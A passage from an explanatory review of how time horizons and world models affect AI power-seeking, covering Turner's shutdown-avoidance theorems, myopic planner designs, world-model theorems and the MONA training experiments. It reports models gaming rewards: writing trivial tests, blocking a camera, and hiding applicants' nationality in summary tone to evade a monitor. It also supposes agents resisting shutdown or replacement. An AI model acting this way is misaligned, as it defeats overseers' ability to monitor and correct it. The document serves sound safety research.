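At a γ of 0.1, state 3 has more POWER, 0.725 to 0.525. At 0.9 the figures are swapped, and the ranking reverses at 0.5. As γ approaches 1, staying in state 1 gives the agent even more POWER, about 0.83, because it can still choose either path.

Turner also gives a formula for power that takes time to reach. If an agent has to pass through ℓ steps without any choices before it reaches a powerful state, then

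POWER now = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER of the later state.

Suppose the later state is ten steps away and offers nine permanent outcomes, so its POWER is 0.9. At the start, an agent with a γ of 0.5 has a POWER of 0.5004, hardly more than if it were stuck. With a γ of 0.9 its POWER is 0.64, and with a γ of 0.99 it is 0.86.

An extremely patient agent cares much less about delays and much more about changes it can't reverse. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ. Turner proves that if the agent can get from any state to any other, all states have the same POWER when γ is 1. Losing a fortune would then not change the agent's POWER, provided it could always earn the fortune back, but being switched off permanently would change it greatly.

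Suppose an agent with random rewards can switch off for good or enter a control room, which it must leave at the next step for one of nine permanent states. When the discount factor γ is near 0, the agent compares only the off state with the control room, and switching off is better for half of all reward functions. When γ is near 1, it compares the off state with the nine permanent states, and switching off is better for only one in ten. Averaged over many goals, a longer time horizon therefore turns indifference to shutdown into a strong tendency to avoid it. Turner and colleagues' most general result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

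Turner speculates that long-horizon agents would also gather resources, because an agent with a million dollars and two years could bring about far more final outcomes than one with a thousand dollars and two months. The theorems don't prove this.

Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to achieve a particular goal. In one of Turner's examples, the path with less POWER has about a 91 percent chance of being the best choice for an agent with a γ of 0.12. Lengthening the horizon also doesn't always push an agent's choices in one direction. One of Turner's proofs considers an agent that can earn either 0.1 per step forever, or nothing for one step, then 1, then nothing after that. If γ is below about 0.113, the agent prefers the steady income because the first payment comes sooner. Between 0.113 and 0.887 it prefers the single large payment, and above 0.887 it prefers the steady income again.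 An agent with a moderately long horizon may therefore choose a large one-time payment that a more patient agent would pass up.

### An agent that can invest

In these examples, the agent always knows all its options. A simple investment problem shows what happens when both its knowledge and its time horizon vary. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step from ordinary work. It could instead spend k steps earning nothing while it gains access to something useful, such as more computers, and then earn g per step forever.

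Ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. The investment is worth gγ^k/(1 − γ), because its income is g times as large but starts k steps later. Investing is therefore better when

gγ^k > 1, which means γ > g^(−1/k).

If the investment triples the agent's income, γ must be above about 0.896 when the investment takes 10 steps and above about 0.989 when it takes 100. These values correspond to horizons of about 10 and 92 steps by the usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ). So the agent's horizon has to be roughly as long as the delay when the investment triples its income.

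Unlike a fixed deadline, discounting never rules out an investment, because a large enough gain can make up for any delay. An agent with a γ of 0.9 would wait 100 steps if its income then rose about 38,000-fold. A maximum reward limits the possible gain. If ordinary work already earns 90 percent of the maximum, no investment can raise the agent's income by more than about 11 percent, and a 10-step investment is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.990. This supports the proposal to give score-seeking systems most of the available score, at least if they discount the future.

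A risk of failure raises the threshold, as it does for the break-in before a deadline. If the 10-step investment succeeds half the time and failure leaves the agent with nothing, it is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.960. If it succeeds no more than a third of the time, it isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

If the agent's model omits the investment, no discount factor makes the agent choose it. The same is true if the model includes the necessary actions but predicts that they lead back to an income of 1, since γ^k is always less than 1. The model can also include the investment but represent it inaccurately. An agent with a γ of 0.95 would accept the 10-step investment if its model had the correct length, but would refuse if the model put the length at 30 steps, because the threshold would then be 0.964.

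The table shows what an agent would do if it might know about two ways of tripling its income, one that takes 10 steps and one that takes 100.

| Investments in the model | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | works | works | works |
| Only the 100-step one | works | works | invests |
| Both | works | invests | invests |

An agent with a γ of 0.95 starts investing when it learns about the faster route, although its goal hasn't changed. Even an agent with a γ of 0.6 would take a two-step route if it found one. A broader world model can therefore lower the time horizon at which seeking power becomes worthwhile, because it may include quicker ways to gain power. A longer horizon cannot make up for not knowing about an option, although training for long-range goals may lead a system to learn about it.

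### A planner that looks only N steps ahead

Designers can limit an agent's time horizon by building the limit into the program that chooses its actions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that learn a model of the real world and then plan in a deliberately altered version of it. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and takes the same action in the real one. In the short-horizon design, the altered world ends after N steps, so the agent adds up only the rewards until then. Its learned model can still contain any amount of information about what happens later.

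This design keeps knowledge and time horizon separate, but it requires a system with a distinct planner that engineers can edit. A large language model has no obvious place to set N. The design also relies on the planner staying as the engineers wrote it, and Holtman treats protecting the agent's computing core as a separate problem. In addition, the rewards within the N steps must not be proxies for later events. If the reward were a company's share price, the agent could have reason to arrange profits many years away, because expected profits can raise the price today.

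Without discounting, the investment problem becomes the same calculation as for seizing computers before a deadline, with N as the time left. If investing triples income, it is better only if N is above 15 for an investment that takes 10 steps, or above 150 for one that takes 100. The planner's deadline moves forward after every step, though, so a planner with an N of 12 will never choose the 10-step investment, however long the agent runs.

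But it might gain the same power gradually. Suppose the agent can make five upgrades in a row, each taking 2 steps and raising its income by 25 percent. Over the next 12 steps, ordinary work earns 12, while one upgrade followed by work earns 1.25 × 10, or 12.5. The agent makes the upgrade, looks 12 steps ahead again, and finds the next one worthwhile for the same reason. After 10 steps it has made all five, and its income has roughly tripled. If upgrades were unlimited, it would keep upgrading and never return to work.

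Ordinary discounting doesn't have this weakness. Each upgrade is worthwhile if 1.25γ² > 1, and all five together are worthwhile if 1.25⁵γ¹⁰ > 1. Both conditions require γ to be above about 0.894. A developer who uses an N-step planner has to consider how much power the agent could gain through a series of small upgrades that are each worthwhile within N steps, not just how much it could gain in one attempt.

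### The boxed myopic agent

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed a different limit in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their boxed myopic agent is a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent displays text, the operator responds and enters rewards, and the agent tries to maximise only its total reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode. The operator may later act on the text the agent displayed, but by then all the rewards for that episode have been given. The agent therefore has no reason to seek power in the outside world, even if that power would be useful in a longer episode.

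The room has to prevent the agent from affecting anything outside before the episode ends. The agent might still manipulate the operator to get a higher reward, and its advice could do harm once the operator leaves. The design removes the agent's reason to plan for effects outside the room after the episode, but it doesn't guarantee that the advice is good.

The agent also has to understand correctly when its rewards become final. It might believe that its reward is whatever number a certain file will contain next year. If nobody has ever edited the file after an episode, this belief predicts past rewards as well as the truth does, so training data alone can't rule it out. But the belief would give the agent a reason to influence people outside so that somebody would raise the number later.

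Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the agent favour models that need less memory. They assume that a model needs more memory if it tracks how events outside the room after the episode affect the reward. They also assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. Their guarantee applies only in the limit, after enough experience, some of it from episodes in which a human chooses the actions. Their agent is an idealised algorithm, not a practical program.

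The proof thus needs an assumption about the agent's world model as well as a short-term goal. The reason resembles Mallen's point about score-seeking systems, whose time horizons depend on when they think their scores will be settled. The danger here is a mistaken belief that connects the agent's present reward to distant events, not a broad model in itself.

### Thorstad's criticism of power-seeking theorems

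In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems provide little support for predictions of AI catastrophe. He points out that something can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner's theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both without taking control from anyone.

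Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. An agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what they would have been if its rewards had been rearranged. The count could matter if designers were likely to end up with one of the rearranged reward functions by mistake, but the theorems don't show that they are. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help, insult, mug or murder an old lady. Most rearrangements of the moral values of these actions would favour harming her, but this gives no reason to expect someone with even moderate moral motivation to do so.

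The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like count sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland over staying active in the world. Turner could accept this, but designers could then avoid the danger by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. Alternatively, Turner could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. But then one could no longer infer from the number of states that agents would avoid shutdown, and would have to consider what they value.

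The best reply is to accept that last point and argue from particular goals. Counting sheep in Dreamland produces no more electricity than being switched off, so an agent whose goal is to supply electricity has a reason to avoid both, however many states each contains. The result in the investment problem likewise depends on what the agent earns, not on a count of possible reward functions. This reply preserves a reason for seeking power, but it doesn't show that the agent would seek enough to disempower people. That depends on what else the agent values and which options it has.

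Turner had already tried in his thesis to make the counting argument more realistic. Because designers try to choose good reward functions, the thesis extends the results to cases in which only some reward functions are plausible. It also drops the assumption that agents choose optimally, and its theorems cover any decision-making process that can be redirected towards many different outcomes by changing its settings. If more of those outcomes require power than don't, most settings will lead to power-seeking. This answers the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but Thorstad replies that the inference from these theorems to the goals advanced AI systems would learn is still a conjecture.

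Turner has been harsher about the earlier results. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about them, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume that an agent maximises its reward function, but a real system may learn to pursue something else. The same problem affects the discount factor, since a trained system need not discount the future at the rate used in training.

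## Mathematical results on what long-range goals require of a world model

In the power-seeking theorems, the time horizon of an agent's goals can increase while its world model stays the same. Developers may not be able to separate the two in training. If a system needs an accurate world model to succeed at distant goals, then training it to succeed at them will also teach it about the world, perhaps including things the developer would rather it didn't know.

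Researchers have long disagreed about whether successful agents need world models. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that under the 1970 theorem, even a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model. They prove the stronger result that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions.

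### Goals built from ordered sub-goals

Richens and colleagues use a Markov decision process without rewards or a discount factor. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

The agent is given a goal to achieve rather than rewards to collect. The simplest goals are conditions to bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these conditions, called sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can deal with a faulty machine either by repairing it, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. If the repair takes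 12 steps and the report takes one, the depth is 12.

The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves each goal up to depth n at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible robot could deal with the machine only 60 percent of the time, a robot with this failure rate would do so at least 54 percent of the time.

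### How a choice between two goals reveals a prediction

Suppose pressing a reset button restarts a stopped machine with probability 0.7. To find out what a robot's behaviour implies about this number, an observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. If the robot turns left first, it succeeds when at most k of its next ten presses restart the machine. If it turns right first, it succeeds when more than k of them do. The robot can't switch after its first move, so that move shows which result it treats as more likely.

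A robot with a failure rate of zero turns right for every k up to 6, because the chance of more than six restarts is about 65 percent. It turns left when k is 7, because the chance of more than seven is only 38 percent. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 only needs 60 percent of the best possible chance of success. When k is 7, the best possible chance is 62 percent, and 60 percent of that is about 37 percent. Turning right has a 38 percent chance of success, so the robot could still turn right. It would then switch at 8, and the estimate would be 0.8.

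By repeating this test for every state, action and outcome, the observer can estimate all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent. More presses make each estimate more precise but also make the goal deeper. The first move is one sub-goal, and each press adds two more (returning to the stopped machine to press the button, and getting the required result), so ten presses require a goal of depth 21.

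### The error bound

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits how far these estimates can be from the truth. If P is the true probability of a transition, and the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, then

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error bound is 0.1 at depth 51, which allows 25 attempts, and 0.05 at depth 201, which allows 100. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the bound, just as quadrupling the number of respondents halves the margin of error in an opinion poll.

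Even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound reaches 0.05 at a depth of 2,001. But a real agent's failure rate may be higher than 0.9 at such depths, because small losses on each sub-goal can multiply, as they do in Barak and Edelman's formula for dead ends. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, its failure rate will exceed any fixed level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

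Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because querying an agent about deeper goals can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have.

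These agents planned with a model they had learned, but the recovery method had no access to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can infer a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, and only the proof supports that claim. Richens and colleagues also caution that the proof shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

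### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless at depth 1, where n − 1 is zero. Theorem 2 covers depth-1 goals in which the agent has to reach the target state immediately after its first action. An agent can be optimal at all such goals even if its choices imply nothing about the probability of any transition.

This is because the agent only needs to know which action is best. A robot with one chance to open a door should press the green button if it works more often than the red one, whether the buttons work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 9 and 8 percent. The proof uses a more extreme case, in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with those effects having any probability between 0 and 1.

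An agent with immediate goals can still have a world model. A language model fine-tuned to give the best next reply would still have the broad knowledge it gained in pretraining. Theorem 2 shows only that nobody could infer a world model from success at immediate goals, so it gives developers no reason to expect a myopic system to lack knowledge of the world.

The agents in Theorem 2 are also far more short-sighted than most systems called myopic. The supermarket's buyer with a one-day goal might have to check the stock, ask three suppliers for prices, wait for their answers, place orders and arrange deliveries. If it can do this reliably for many different combinations of steps, Theorem 1 is the relevant one. By contrast, the goal "eventually get a bridge built here" has a depth of 1, even if the bridge takes thirty years.

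Goal depth is therefore a number of sub-goals, not a length of time. It is closer to METR's task-length horizon than to the time horizon of a goal, because it describes how many steps an agent can complete in sequence when asked. Theorem 1 makes no assumption about what the agent would pursue without being given a goal. If today's task has many dependent steps, a system whose only goal is a high score on it still needs an accurate model of whatever the task involves.

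### Randomised agents and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that an agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and can see the state of its environment. Language-model agents usually pick their words partly at random, and no agent can see everything that matters in a company. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

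For randomised agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between turning left and right by tossing a coin, and its choices would give no information. An agent with a lower failure rate has to favour the better option whenever one is much more likely to succeed. The resulting bound is weaker than for deterministic agents. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of zero and 100 attempts, it is about 0.073 instead of 0.05.

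The result also holds if the agent can't tell which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it, because the test goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually come back to the machine and press the button as many times as the goal requires, though it may never know that it has achieved the goal. Its only real decision is the first move, and for that it needs to know how often the button works.

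Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. It would also fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, since an agent that always sees the same thing could then be optimal without any model. These conditions make the extension less informative about real systems than its title suggests. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead study an environment that repeatedly resets. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must have a model that predicts what it will observe.

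A further result from Cifuentes requires an agent to master only goals with two alternatives, such as one success or s failures in a row. The tests with ten presses involve many more alternatives, since the restarts could come in any order. Suppose an optimal agent would rather aim for three failures in a row than one success, but would rather aim for one success than four failures in a row. These two choices alone put the probability of success between about 0.28 and 0.32. With deeper goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the general bound of Theorem 1.

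*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent be competent at every test goal and assumes only that its average failure rate is low. This assumption is more realistic for a system that is good at most things and very bad at a few. The resulting bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the goals get deeper and another that doesn't. The second part is always larger than the average failure rate, so for an agent with an average failure rate of 5 percent, no depth can guarantee an average error below 0.05.

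### What a narrow long-range planner can leave out

All these theorems concern the accuracy of a model within a given environment, not its breadth. The mathematician chooses which states the environment contains. If the states are positions on a Go board, a player that can carry out long sequences of goals must know how moves change the board, but the theorem doesn't require it to know that the board is in a data centre. The term "world model" is misleading here. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use it for many different things, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of an environment.

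Lu and colleagues observe that agents often succeed even when their model is completely wrong about parts of their environment they don't rely on. They present a way to check an agent's model one transition at a time, and prove a tighter error bound for the transitions that pass. The check requires knowing each transition's true probability, or having a good estimate of it, so it suits a simulator better than the open world.

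One experiment tested an agent in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were placed where the agent's world model had passed an accuracy check, it consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed where the model had failed the check, the same agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent was competent at long-range tasks only where its model was accurate, but its ignorance about the pen and paper didn't stop it from opening the door.

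Rare events are especially easy to leave out of a world model. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never happening in 100 attempts, so an agent that thinks the event impossible would make the same choices in the test as one that knows the true probability. For this event, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the event's probability. A system could do very well at long tasks without learning about an audit that happens once in a thousand days.

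Theorem 1 also doesn't prove that a long-range planner must be able to foresee its own replacement, the event that mattered most to the purchasing system. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent can't return from a permanent shutdown. Their test also requires the agent to try the same action dozens of times, whereas a company replaces a particular system once.

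A less formal version of the argument still applies, but it depends on what actions the system can take. Most of what the grid controller aims at over ten years comes after its planned replacement. If it could prevent the replacement by sending the right messages, leaving the engineers out of its model would make it miss most of its goal. But if it can only open and close switches, and no pattern of switching would change the engineers' minds, modeling them wouldn't help. A system with a narrow model can therefore be competent over long horizons, as long as its actions can't usefully influence anything outside the model. When the system gains an action that affects more of the world, such as sending email, a wider model can become useful, and training may then favor one.

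The theorems assume that a system achieves its goals, so they imply nothing about a planner that aims ten years ahead and usually fails. They do help a developer judge claims that a system is narrow. If a system reliably completes long and varied tasks that depend on how managers respond, its behaviour must encode fairly accurate predictions about managers, whatever data its developer meant to train it on.

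Reliable success in one environment may not carry over to another. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. The grid controller might know that demand and transformer temperature rise together after certain actions, and predict both perfectly. If an engineer installed a new cooling system, the controller would need to know whether the heat had been affecting demand or the reverse. An agent that has to adapt to a changed environment therefore needs to know more than one that only pursues new goals in a familiar environment.

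### Why an inaccurate model favours a short planning horizon

A model's accuracy also affects how far ahead it is worth planning. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation discount factor, γₑ, which is part of the problem and is used to measure the agent's performance, from the planning discount factor, γ, which the agent uses to choose its actions. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited computing power can do no better than to set γ equal to γₑ. If the model is estimated from limited experience, a smaller γ can lead to better performance, even as measured with γₑ.

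The cause is overfitting, in which a system mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. After only a few trials of each action, some long plans will look excellent by luck. A planner picks the plan that looks best, so it tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high. In the investment problem, an agent's model might wrongly predict that a worthless 10-step investment will triple the agent's income. If the agent plans with a γ of 0.99, it invests and loses nearly 10 percent of its total income, discounted by the same γ. With a γ of 0.8 it keeps working, but it would do so even if the investment really would triple its income.

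Jiang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the loss from planning with an estimated model is no more than

R × [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √( log(2SAΠ/ε) / 2N )

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, future rewards have no weight, so there is normally only one such policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, Π rises to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches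 1. With more policies to choose from, the agent can more easily choose one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

The bound is too loose for calculating the best horizon. When γₑ is 0.99, an agent can lose at most 100R, and the first term alone is 90R for a γ of 0.9. But the bound correctly predicts that some intermediate γ will often do best, and that the best γ will rise with more data. Jiang and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps by the usual rule of thumb. Agents learned from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average was never above about 0.65, which corresponds to about three steps.

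They also found that a planner with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulations did best at an intermediate planning depth, and that the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up, again found that intermediate discount factors worked best and that the best value rose as the model improved. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) report in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that short planning horizons may be especially useful when an agent can't see the whole state.

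The best horizon can also vary within a single environment. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), the agent learns how large its model's errors are around each state and plans further ahead where they are small. A company's AI system might similarly plan months ahead for the servers, which it understands well, but only days ahead for the regulators.

A more accurate model doesn't always make an agent better at long-range planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version that best predicted one step ahead was the worst at reaching distant goals. One possible explanation is that its sharper predictions led the planner to choose extreme actions, but the versions also differed in how much context they used, and three versions are too few to separate the two effects. The result is compatible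 with Theorem 1, under which an accurate model is necessary but not sufficient for reliable success at deep goals.

A purchasing system with a ten-year goal but a very limited model of its suppliers might still get the best results by planning one week at a time. It would look to its developers much like a system with a one-week goal. If it later received better data about the suppliers, it could start making ten-year plans without any change in its goal.

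## Training experiments on time horizon

Behaviour alone may not reveal how far ahead a system's goals extend, so experimenters often start with training, where they can control how much later rewards count. Even setting the discount factor to zero, so that later rewards count for nothing, doesn't always make a system short-sighted.

### Learning to invest with a discount factor of zero

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether agents that learn only from immediate reward might still give up reward now to earn more later. In their main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Compared with taking, giving lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Always giving averages 0 points per step, and always taking averages −0.5. But taking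 always earns more at the present step, so an agent trained with a discount factor of zero should learn to take.

With a simple learning algorithm, agents learned to take. When the researchers added an outer loop of population-based training, large populations often ended up giving more than they took. This method trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but agents that had recently given were receiving the benefit when the outer loop compared scores, so it tended to copy them.

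One cause of giving is an outer loop that takes a longer view. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which added up rewards over an interval, agents learned to give only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training could produce giving even with one-step intervals, probably because an agent that gives now was likely giving a moment ago too, which raises its present score. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, can make a similar mistake without any outer loop. Nearly every take in a long spell of taking follows another take and earns −0.5, while nearly every gift in a long spell of giving earns 0, so the estimate for giving can end up higher. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agents gave 80 to 90 percent of the time.

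Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its gift. This reduced giving almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations where the outer loop acted at very short intervals. With ten agents and an outer loop that acted after every step, giving still reached 20 percent.

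Context swapping failed in a simulated news recommender. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, and it could raise its score by changing what users liked or by driving away users who were hard to predict. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't raise their scores this way.

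Each agent in the give-or-take test had one adjustable number, which set its probability of taking, so it had no model of the future and nothing one would normally call a goal. The experiment shows what a training process selects for, which can differ from what its discount factor suggests. If a developer trained twenty versions of a language model only on immediate rewards, then deployed whichever had earned the most over three months, that choice would also be an outer loop, with a three-month horizon.

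### How MONA assigns credit

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a Google DeepMind method that shortens the horizon of training without making the system's behaviour short-sighted. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the lack of monitoring.

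Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such a strategy because an early action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. The credit for the action at step i is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

so if disabling the sensor leads to a large reward ten steps later, training makes disabling the sensor more likely. Nobody needs to have approved of it or even noticed it. Under MONA, the credit is only

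rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another AI model, but has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Training then adjusts the system on the basis of this one sum. When the system takes its next action, the process starts again, and nothing the system earns from then on changes the credit for the earlier action.

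Suppose the supermarket's purchasing system starts flattering a manager in March, and the manager approves larger budgets in June. Ordinary training would reinforce the flattery because it led to the larger budgets. MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought in March that flattering the manager was a good idea. Under MONA, the system learns to plan ahead from the overseer's predictions rather than from later results. It could still learn to order Christmas stock in October, because an overseer can see why that is useful.

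Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA could therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer, but it would gain nothing by preparing a deception to increase later rewards.

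### Two tests with language models

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, had to solve short programming problems. It first wrote ten tests for its program, and another copy of Gemini scored them for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote the program, and its score for the program was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The score for writing tests had a tenth of the weight.

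Ordinary training rewards the model for writing easy tests, but MONA does not. Suppose a set of thorough tests and a set of trivial ones are equally correct, so each earns 0.1. The program passes six of the ten thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training, the thorough set gets a total credit of 0.7 and the trivial set gets 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets get 0.1, so training favors neither.

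The experiment gave this result in ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, then wrote programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. It scored higher than the MONA-trained model during training but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it learned.

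The second test involved loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then saw only that summary when accepting or rejecting the loan. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the supposedly correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

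With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income just above her expenses, it praised her very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities made its decisions much less accurate. Under MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference. MONA did not reward a summary for the decision that followed it, so the model had no incentive to hide a message there.

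In both tests, the researchers started from the same pretrained model, with the same broad knowledge, and gave both methods the same rewards. They changed only how far back training carried those rewards. This is good evidence that a longer training horizon can teach a broadly informed model to evade oversight. But each task had only two steps, and the results don't show what goals the models had. A model might write honest summaries because its goal is to get approval for each one, because it has learned a habit, or because it has a different goal that doesn't affect its behavior in this task.

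### A direct change of horizon

The third MONA test varied the time horizon. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to put only one box in the hole, but the agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

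Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's best actions for optimisation horizons from 1 to 50 steps, with approval based on a strategy that pushes in a single box. With a horizon of one step, the agent did as its designers intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. The agent's model of its world was complete and accurate at every horizon, and its goal had the same horizon as the calculation, so the experiment isolates the effect of time horizon unusually well, though only in a world with a few boxes and one camera.

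When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job reliably. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without tampering at some horizons. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to push in a box at all, but it tampered less than an agent with very inaccurate approval. The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, and with ordinary training the networks learned the camera trick in two of three runs.

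A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher total reward. In an example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better of two paths and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and earns −91. An agent that looks ahead to the end would take the better path. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a harmful plan by accident, then find that the rest of the plan lies within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such plans.

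### What MONA costs

MONA lowers the score a system achieves by the measure used in training. In the loan test, the lost points came from discrimination, so losing them did no harm. In other cases, a lower score would mean worse performance. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a program trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

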